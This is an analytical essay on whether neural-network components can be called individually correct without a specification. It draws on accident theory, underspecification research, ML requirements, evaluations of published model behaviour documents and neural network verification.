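# Can Learned AI Components Be Called Individually Correct?

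## Correctness, specifications and accidents caused by interaction

Engineers call a part of a system correct when it does what its specification requires. Safety research has long dealt with accidents in which each part works as specified but the combination fails. This description assumes that someone specified what each part had to do before it went into service. Neural networks usually have no such specification. An image classifier or a language model gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules, and people mostly use training where they cannot write the rules. If learned components cannot be called correct, this account of accidents may not describe the failures of AI systems at all, and remedies based on it may not prevent them.

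### What a specification makes possible

A component is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can build, test or replace separately. A specification states the acceptable outputs for each permitted input. It must be independent of the component, because a description copied from the component's actual behaviour would make every component correct, however badly it worked. A component is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input, so one wrong output on an untested permitted input makes it incorrect even if it has passed a million tests.

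Verifying a component means checking that its makers built it to the specification. Validating it means checking that the specification was right, so that a component built to it serves its purpose in actual use. A component can pass verification and fail validation, and in software this seems to be the more dangerous failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses "correctness" to mean consistency of the code with the requirements, and argues that techniques which only ensure this do little for safety. Leveson attributes nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements and hardly any to coding errors. Lutz's data on 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft offer some support. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the documented requirements and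 what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system.

Specifications are useful when engineers combine components. Suppose component A passes its output to component B. A's specification consists of a set of permitted inputs, P(A), and a relation R(A) that holds between an input x and an output y when y is acceptable for x. B's specification likewise consists of P(B) and R(B). The composition rule requires that every output R(A) accepts for a permitted input of A lie in P(B). If this condition holds and both components are correct, then for any x in P(A), A's output y is acceptable for x and is a permitted input for B, so B's output z is acceptable for y. The combined system therefore does what the two specifications jointly imply on every permitted input. Engineers can check the condition from the specifications alone, and they can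 later replace A with any other component that meets A's specification without checking B again.

The condition can fail even with hand-written software. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One acts on the tag "[:weather:]" in a blog post, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag and the reader sees garbled text. Better specifications would not easily have prevented this. If each plugin's specification permits only the user's original post as input, no two plugins can run one after the other. If it permits a post that any other plugin may already have altered, the plugin's developer can promise nothing definite about what happens to the user's text.

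Where the condition does hold, the benefits are large. Kästner and colleagues show them with a tax calculator that has three components: one computes adjusted gross income, one computes deductions (some of which depend on the income bracket), and one writes out the return. Suppose a taxpayer's adjusted gross income is 60,000, but a bug makes the income component return 50,000. The deductions component then returns the right deduction for an income of 50,000, and the reporting component prints both numbers as it received them. Two figures on the form are now wrong, but only the income component is faulty, and anyone can find the fault by checking each component's output against the inputs it received. Nobody would describe this program as 95% accurate, and if it got 98% of users' returns right, its makers would treat the other 2% as a defect.

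Kästner and colleagues also conclude that correcting a faulty component should never make the whole system less correct, though strictly this holds only if the other components are correct. Suppose the income bug had also kept every income below 100,000, so that faulty code for the higher brackets never ran. Once somebody repairs the income component, that code runs and high earners get wrong deductions. The faulty code was a latent failure, one already present in the system that no test or use had yet triggered. Two bugs can even cancel out, so that fixing one makes a previously correct return wrong. But when a correct repair makes some result worse, engineers can still use the specifications to find a definite second bug and repair that too.

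Few real programs have textbook-quality specifications. Most specifications are informal text, such as a software library's documentation, and many cover only part of the behaviour or exist only in people's heads. Kästner and colleagues think the argument still holds, because engineers could in principle write a specification if asked, and they use their shared understanding of what the software should do to settle who must fix what. The tax example describes an ideal that conventional engineering only roughly matches.

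### How training and testing work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are usually random at the start of training. Developers supply examples, such as correctly labelled photographs, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. In symbols, it searches for weights w that make the average loss L(f(x; w), y) small over the training pairs of input x and desired output y. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word; later rounds of training favour answers that people or other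 programs rate highly. To test the network, developers run it on examples kept out of training and count the mistakes. The error rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated input distribution, on which someone judges the output wrong. The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, in the test set or in use, and the same network can have quite different error rates under different distributions.

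The examples define the acceptable output only for the inputs they contain, which is one reason why a learned component rarely has a full specification. Developers therefore judge it by how often it is right. Kästner and colleagues remark that for some hard problems people would be happy if 30% of the answers were right, while for others 99% is "okay but not great". The composition rule can't use such a number, because each step of its proof must hold for every permitted input. When a component that is right 99% of the time gives a wrong answer, it passes the next component something that neither specification covers.

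### Perrow's system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents in complex systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and published it as a book in 1984. Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or grasp in time. Perrow's definition, quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*, covers interactions "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". In a tightly coupled system, what happens to one part immediately affects the next because there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a phrase of Perrow's that Maas (2018) uses in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*.

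Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach the class if a professor falls ill. Most manufacturing is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but Perrow's *Normal Accidents* counts it as a linear system, the opposite of a complex one. His reason is that if the dam breaks, "a component simply failed", and people can understand that failure even when they can do nothing about it.

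A system accident, in Perrow's sense, occurs when several small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and tight coupling spreads the effects before the operators understand what is going on. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells the everyday example that opens Perrow's book. Somebody due at a job interview breaks the coffee pot that morning and then gets locked out without the car keys. A neighbour's car will not run because its generator has died, and the buses are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and had a backup, but together they keep the person from getting to the interview. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

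Researchers disagree about whether these accidents are also inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions but find him too pessimistic. Perrow showed convincingly that backup devices add complexity and sometimes cause the accident themselves. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy is only one remedy, and among the worst. Designers can also use less hazardous materials or deliberately loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far apart. Their argument seems stronger on this point, since designers can use Perrow's two dimensions to identify what to reduce.

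### Leveson's component interaction accidents

The Mars Polar Lander crashed without any component failing. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so they wrote the software to shut down the descent engines when it received one. The engines shut down too early, and the lander hit the surface. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, which arises from interactions among components that all satisfy their individual requirements. In a component failure accident, one or more components do not meet their requirements.

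The failure on Mars was consistent with the composition rule. The legs were allowed to emit noise, the software had to treat a leg signal as landing, and the craft did what the two specifications jointly implied. The mistake was in the specifications, because nobody had written into the software's requirements that the legs could produce noise, or that the software should ignore their signals while the craft was more than forty metres up. Verification would have passed both components, and only validation of the complete design could have caught the error.

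In Perrow's book, accidents combine failures, usually several small ones, whereas in Leveson's they can occur without any failure. Dulac and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote. The two theories are easy to confuse, partly because their vocabulary overlaps. In the lecture slides *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) used Perrow's term "system accident" for cases in which no component may have failed.

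### What a missing specification does to the two theories

Leveson defines failure in terms of requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Leveson adds that there can be no failure where there are no requirements, "either specified or assumed", since any behaviour is then acceptable. Under a strict reading of this definition, a neural network with no requirements would never fail, but it would also never work as required. An accident is a component interaction accident only if it involves components that met their requirements on that occasion. For a learned component, there may be no requirement that covers the occasion, and then nobody can say whether the accident belongs in this class.

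In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla driving on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, which suggests that a component missed something it should have detected. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) pairs this statement with the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" in the car's path. On that reading, the vision component did not fail, just as the brakes did not fail in Leveson's example. The investigators blamed a design that let the driver rely on the automation for long stretches. The crash is a component failure if the assumed requirement is "detect obstacles on the road", but an interaction accident under the designers' narrower requirement.

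The lack of a complete specification is less of a problem for Perrow's theory. The theory requires small failures, and people can judge that a particular output was wrong without a rule for every permitted input, as they routinely do with learned components. A component with a 2% error rate regularly produces such failures. They are harder to notice, however. Maas notes that for some AI applications it may be unclear what a near-accident would look like, so operators lose the warnings from which other industries learn. Maas attributes this to the opacity of the systems, but the lack of an agreed standard for a wrong output would have the same effect.

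Much of Leveson's practical advice also survives, because it starts from the whole system and works down to the components. Leveson wants engineers to name the states that the system must never enter and to design against them, whatever the components do. Dobbe applies this to AI using the example of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Developers may adjust the model until its outputs pass some measure of fairness. But if the police using it already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data that brings the bias back. Finding this hazard requires analysing the police and the model as one system, and that analysis hardly depends on whether the model ever had a specification.

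An interaction failure is a system failure that arises from how components combine and that testing each component alone does not reveal. This wider term covers the accidents Leveson describes and many of those Perrow describes. It also applies to learned components, because engineers can test a neural network alone whether or not they can call it correct.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Several authors have placed AI on Perrow's chart, and Maas makes the most direct case. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so their operators cannot anticipate or reconstruct what the systems do. Many run on networks or in competitive settings such as high-frequency trading, where they act faster than people can intervene. Maas concludes that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Perrow's complaint about redundancy also applies to AI, since monitoring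 software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires are further components that can fail unnoticed. Maas allows exceptions, such as an algorithm that advises on prison sentences, which is not tightly coupled to the outcome because courts act on its output slowly and have time to spot an error.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn the chart into a procedure. The analyst picks something that the AI component controls, rates the coupling and the complexity of interactions around it, and reads off the risk of a system accident:

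| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | medium | high | catastrophic |
| Medium | low | medium | high |
| Low | low | low | medium |

Williams and Yampolskiy advise simplifying the AI component's surroundings and adding central control when the risk is medium or higher. Applying the method to a household vacuuming robot, they rate its movement as medium risk and the cleanliness of the floor as low, with a few hundred dollars as the worst conceivable damage from movement. In a footnote, they report that after they had written this, a similar robot got caught in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They concede that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible. The ratings depend on which harms the analyst can imagine. They also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the AI component,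 so Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating the exercise with different boundaries.

Coupling has been the weaker part of the case. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) rated AI systems at the time as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change. Soon afterwards, the newsletter *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* cited OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which connect a language model to outside services, as a sign that it had. Designers can also reduce coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car that takes spoken commands through a language model could have a screen on which the user must confirm each operation.

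Bianchi and colleagues also add two dimensions to Perrow's. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run an AI model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. Incompleteness means that AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of performance, and that what works in one setting may not work in another. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time. For incompleteness, they draw on a 2021 workshop paper by Chan, which also applied normal accident theory to AI and warned that poor performance on data unlike the training data can have unwanted consequences once a model is in use.

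Incompleteness is the addition to Perrow's two dimensions that matters most for correctness. Those dimensions describe how failures spread and combine, but not where they come from. In a nuclear plant, a valve that sticks has departed from its specification, and someone can replace it with one that does not stick. A model that errs on some share of its inputs, however, is behaving as its developers expected. The failures that lead to accidents in Perrow's theory are then part of normal operation from the start, and no repair can return the model to a correct state because it was never in one. Williams and Yampolskiy likewise advise operators to expect the AI component to fail and to keep a suitable backup ready.

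### Two opposed views

On a pessimistic view, if nobody can state what a learned component guarantees, nobody can check the condition in the composition rule, and testing the parts separately does little to predict how the whole will behave. Blame becomes hard to assign, and repairing one part may worsen another that had adapted to its mistakes. This dependence, in which changing one learned component alters how well another works, is called entanglement. On this view, interaction failures are both more common and harder to detect than in conventional engineering, which at least has imperfect specifications.

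The other view is that the problem comes from building such systems in pieces. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts all the components together to improve the final output. Each component adapts to the others' actual outputs, including their errors, so mismatches gradually diminish without anyone having to foresee them. Kästner and colleagues partly support this view. They observe that people divide a system into components because they cannot hold all of it in their heads, a limit that learning algorithms do not share. Self-driving research includes both designs. Baidu's Apollo system combines 18 models, while other researchers have trained a single network to go from raw sensor data to the steering angle. Bianchi and colleagues consider the loss of intermediate checkpoints a disadvantage of such single networks.

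Kästner and colleagues do not fully take either side. Conventional software already suffers from weak specifications and unforeseen interactions, and engineers have found ways to cope with both. Kästner and colleagues think machine learning makes these problems worse but does not create a new one. The pessimists are right only if it makes them so much worse that the existing ways of coping fail. Their opponents are right only if joint training removes interaction failures on inputs both inside and outside the training data, and if developers can train the whole system together.

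## Why learned components come without a full specification

Kästner and colleagues base their middle position on the lack of specifications. They start from the fact that people mostly train a model when nobody can write the rule, for instance to describe any photograph in one sentence.

A specification would have to state whether each output is acceptable, but people may disagree about even a single one. For example, two human judges rating entries in an image captioning contest can reasonably disagree about the same caption for the same photograph. The organisers can appoint one judge or take a vote, but that settles only the captions already judged. A specification would also have to cover photographs the judges have never seen.

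Many tasks are less ambiguous. People who look at a traffic light, for example, will agree on whether it is red. For these tasks, the argument depends on what engineers expect. If tax software gets one return wrong, it has a bug. But if a vision model misreads one traffic light in a thousand, its developers already knew that such errors would happen, so they learn little from a single case.

Kästner and colleagues treat both situations as a lack of specification, but the consequences differ. "Correct" has no settled meaning for captions on which judges disagree, but its meaning is mostly settled for the traffic light, so a model that sometimes misreads the light is incorrect. It is not fully settled because the obvious rule, "report red when the light is red", refers to the light, whereas the component receives only pixels. A photograph taken straight into the sun may not contain enough information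 to tell whether the light is red, and probably nobody has written down what the component should report then.

Developers instead judge how well a model fits its purpose, and Kästner and colleagues remark that this "does not compose nicely". Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on test inputs that people prepared. When its inputs come from another model, their distribution changes and the 99% may no longer apply, even if the other model is also 99% accurate. Developers therefore can't calculate the accuracy of the pair from the two figures.

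### Training data as a specification

One reply is that a learned component's training examples are its specification. A specification must be independent of the component, which rules out the trained model itself, because comparing a model with itself can never reveal an error. Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, in *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, nonetheless suggest that people can see the model as "a specification based on training data". The data and the training objective together are independent of the component, because developers choose them before training. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call such a specification "inductively defined", and ask what anyone could verify the system against without an explicit one. It is less clear whether the data and objective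 determine what the component should do with an input that is not among the examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that training procedures are often underspecified, meaning that they can return many different models that do equally well on test examples from the same source as the training data. Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from this period determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

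For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the start each infected person infects βD others, which is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The same equations then predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. The starting values somebody gave the fitting program determine which forecast it returns.

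Neural networks have millions of unknowns instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

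The increase in spread matters more for this question than the drop in accuracy. If the training photographs had simply been misleading, all 50 copies should have failed to about the same extent. They did not, so the examples and the objective must have only partly determined the behaviour on pixelated images, and the seed determined the rest.

Any two copies also disagreed, on average, on 16% of the ordinary test photographs, despite their nearly identical scores. The problem therefore remains even if a defender of the reply says that pixelated images were never permitted inputs. The data and the objective fixed only an average, but a specification has to cover individual outputs. A larger classifier that had first trained on a far bigger collection of images did better, with 86.2% accuracy and disagreement between copies on 6.4% of the ordinary photographs, so scale reduced the problem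 without removing it.

Medical models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on those images than on the standard test. Two of the copies produced nearly identical confidence scores for images from the familiar cameras but markedly different scores for images from the new one.

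More than five years later, OpenAI still counts a related problem among the reasons its language models do not always behave as intended. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It adds that OpenAI's training techniques help but "are not a complete solution". Although this is a developer's account rather than a controlled comparison like the one with 50 copies, it suggests that the problem persists in much larger models.

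### Weak specifications in ordinary software

Another reply is that ordinary software has nearly the same problem. Software engineers call it a feature interaction when components that work separately behave unexpectedly together. The standard example comes from telephones. Call waiting alerts someone who is already on the phone to a second call, while call forwarding can send calls to another number when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both and a call arrives during a conversation, the two features conflict. Each may still work exactly as its developers described for a subscriber who has only that feature.

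In the early 1990s telephone companies were adding such features across networks and devices from many manufacturers, and the combinations soon became too complex for developers to foresee. Researchers held competitions to find interactions in written requirements. The two WordPress plugins that garble a weather tag show the same problem on a smaller scale. Interactions are harder still to specify when they involve the physical world. To specify how a heater, a ceiling fan and a window controller each affect a room's temperature, an engineer might need the layout of the house and a model of how air moves through it.

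On this view the difference is only one of degree. But Kästner and colleagues point out that engineers of ordinary software can usually supply a missing specification when asked, and this may set ordinary software apart from learned components. For the busy telephone line, the company might decide that call waiting goes first and forwarding takes over after four rings. That one sentence covers every such call, so programmers can implement it exactly and anyone can check whether they did.

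Engineers can specify a learned component only in part. Suppose a car's vision model labels somebody pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, while the developers of the planning component expected the label "cyclist". The engineers can resolve this ambiguity by deciding that anyone on foot is a pedestrian, and they can relabel the training images to match. But they cannot state which arrangements of pixels show a person on foot, which is largely why they need the network. They also cannot write their decision into the model directly, so they have to add examples, retrain, and measure whether the model now labels such people as pedestrians.

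So the reply seems right about how vague the documents are, but less so about what happens after someone finds a gap. Engineers can often close the gap for good in ordinary software, whereas with a learned component they normally lower the error rate on that kind of input.

Some remedies for feature interaction, however, need no full specification, and these also work for learned components. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency braking and the map may each output a different speed, and designers can make the car always use the lowest. That rule resolves the conflict whether the components are trained or hand-coded. Android phones let the user choose when several apps could handle the same request. Both remedies work only because someone understood the particular application well enough to know which default was safe.

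### Requirements for learned components

People who cannot state the full rule can often still state some things an output must never do. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) that developers should write down such requirements before collecting data and use them at every stage of development.

One example is ROAD-R, a set of 22 driving videos. For each frame, a model draws boxes around road users and traffic lights and assigns each box labels from a set of 41. Researchers wrote 243 logical requirements that define which combinations of labels are allowed. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. They then tested six leading designs of the time. A model assigns a label when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and whatever threshold the researchers chose, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least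 one requirement. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. Some of the training labels broke the requirements too.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years, and so on up to ten. They used records from UK Biobank, a British health study with about 500,000 participants. The predicted risk should never be lower for a longer period, since anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six. Two simpler kinds of model, logistic regression and random forests, broke this requirement for around 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, broke it for more than 99%. The usual performance measure did not reveal the problem, since random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest score.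 The requirement follows from what the training labels mean, yet the models did not reliably learn it, which is further evidence against treating the data as the specification.

To build a requirement into a model, developers can correct training labels that violate it. They can also add a penalty to the loss function for outputs that violate it, which should make violations rarer, or design the network so that it cannot produce a violation. For diabetes, a network could output a non-negative amount of risk for each year, and the program could add these up and cap the total at 100%. The predicted risk would then never fall as the period got longer, even for patients unlike those in the data.

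The learned component is strictly correct with respect to such a property, and the developers of the next component can rely on it. If the vision model can never classify a light as both red and green, they don't have to decide what the planning component should do with that output. Researchers can also sometimes prove that a finished network has a property of this kind.

However, the ROAD-R rules restrict only which labels can go together, not whether the labels match the scene. A model that called every traffic light red would never break the rule against labeling a light both red and green. A driver most needs the model to report red only when the light is red, and nobody can build that requirement into the network by logic alone.

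The catalogue by Villamizar and colleagues also doesn't require engineers to state which individual outputs are acceptable. It lists 45 concerns that they should specify for systems with learned components, from response time to who is responsible for unexpected results. For the model's main task, the suggested entries are acceptable levels of accuracy and similar measures. Eight software professionals who reviewed the catalogue had not been explicitly aware of many of the concerns.

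### Published behaviour documents for language models

AI companies now publish long documents about how their language models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026, and another followed on 29 October. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version organizes the guidance under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and drops much of the detailed advice on style.

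Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) points out that the constitution is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

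Parts of the Model Spec do resemble an ordinary specification. It contains hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and defaults that they can. For example, a model should refuse to help a user build a bomb whatever the user says, but it should generally provide a humorous roast if the user asks for one, despite a default against abuse.

The document is less clearly independent of the models. OpenAI usually aims for it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. When a model learns something in training that conflicts with the document, OpenAI changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document weakens it as an independent standard, although ordinary software teams also rewrite requirements that turn out to be wrong.

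### Tests of these documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and a 2022 set of rules for Google's Sparrow chatbot. For the main measure, each company's own model judged whether that company's models followed its document. Of the answers, 81.6% passed for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The researchers chose prompts to elicit both good and bad answers, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

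Some of the failures came from the wording of the documents. OpenAI's statement on imminent harm required the model to try to prevent the harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Several models answered one prompt with CPR instructions, and the judges marked them as non-compliant, although CPR would prevent the harm. The answers failed verification because the statement had a flaw that validation would have caught.

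Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults of this kind. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. They added slanted versions of the requests, selected for variety, and gave the resulting 300,000-plus scenarios to twelve models from four companies. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

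They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec by a majority vote of three judges, which were also language models. An answer failed if the vote found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the document is probably at fault. The individual cases give this inference some support, but it is not conclusive, because the models could share a defect from training and the judges could be wrong.

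In one case, a request carried some risk but could also have served legitimate research. Complying would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". If that reading is right, the document allowed no acceptable output for this input, so no component could have been correct. In another case, the document permitted too much. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternatives, yet the judges passed every answer.

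The judges often disagreed about what the document meant. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one scenario, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge, OpenAI's o3, accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained no falsehoods. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy, and people could easily disagree on the same point.

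OpenAI's own test used everyday requests instead of deliberate conflicts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

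Guo and Wolfe's grading method may be more informative than their scores. The grader, a language model, received the entire Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt. In one test, a developer has instructed the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, only one haiku is acceptable. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should be sufficient in theory, but that the rubrics made grading more accurate in practice. Each rubric is in effect a specification written for a single conversation.

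Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how far their models adhere to such documents. The preface to *Claude's Constitution* promises openness about departures from the document, since Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Such reports would be useful, but a degree of adherence is again a rate, which the composition rule cannot use.

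All three sets of tests predate the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, which relies more on judgement. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic has made a similar shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though its constitution keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the company wants in difficult cases.

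Relying more on judgement may well improve the models' behaviour, given what a badly worded rule did in the CPR case. It also makes the documents less like specifications, because it is harder to tell from the text which outputs are permitted.

### Which learned components come close

A learned component can have a nearly complete specification if people can check its output without knowing how to produce it. The clearest example is a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. An output is acceptable if a proof-checking program accepts it as a proof of the given statement. This specification covers every input and does not depend on the model. The model may still fail to find a proof, but everybody can agree that it failed. A model that solves equations is similar, because anyone can substitute its solution back into the equation.

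Detectors of traffic lights or pedestrians have a partial specification. People can judge most single outputs and add firm requirements about which labels can occur together, but their rule describes the scene, not the pixels the detector receives. Models that predict risk have an even less complete specification. A predicted diabetes risk of 30% is not wrong just because the patient develops diabetes. Apart from checking requirements such as that predicted risk must not fall as the period gets longer, developers can only compare predictions with outcomes over many patients.

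General-purpose language models are specified more fully for some requests than for others. A few hard rules, such as the ban on helping with bioweapons, come fairly close to a specification for a narrow range of requests, though people can still argue about borderline cases. For most open-ended conversation, careful readers interpret the published guidance differently, and for a caption or a poem there may be no standard beyond the opinions of whoever is judging.

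Some learned components have no specification even for a single output. For example, many systems contain a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers for another network to use. Developers have no basis for saying whether the 200th number should be 0.3 or 0.4, so they can only judge the list by what the rest of the system does with it.

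## Proved properties and error rates as substitutes for correctness

Engineers who cannot show that a learned component is correct can still make a weaker claim. They can prove that every input in some region gives an output with a certain property, even if that property isn't enough to make the output fully acceptable. Or they can estimate how often the component's outputs are fully acceptable.

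In the notation of the composition rule, a component f is correct if R(x, f(x)) holds for every x in the permitted set P. A proved property replaces R with a weaker condition and often replaces P with a smaller region. An error rate keeps R but means only that R(x, f(x)) fails with probability at most e when x comes from a stated input distribution D.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the region, usually far more inputs than anyone could test. It may also run out of time before doing either.

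In the simplest networks, each neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Standard methods handle the sums easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to the second step, which creates two cases per neuron, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

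A toy network with two neurons shows how verifiers avoid most of this work. For an input x between 0 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, x − 0.5), and the output y is the first value minus the second. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The first value lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property because no single x makes the first value 1 and the second 0. The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 0.5. Below the split, the second value is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 0.5. Above it, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves the property for every x in the range. If the limit were 0.4 instead, x = 0.45 would be a counterexample.

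The best current verifiers do roughly this on a large scale. They compute bounds for many subregions at once and split further where the bounds are too loose.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed a large table that scores each possible advisory in each situation, and engineers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to replace it. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and returns a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

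These networks suit verification because people had already decided what the system should do, and because the inputs are physical quantities. "The other aircraft is straight ahead and closing" translates into a range for each of the five inputs, and a property can then state that the network never advises "no turn needed" within those ranges. Nobody can translate "the light is red" into ranges of pixel values in the same way.

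Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked properties of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017), using a verifier that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

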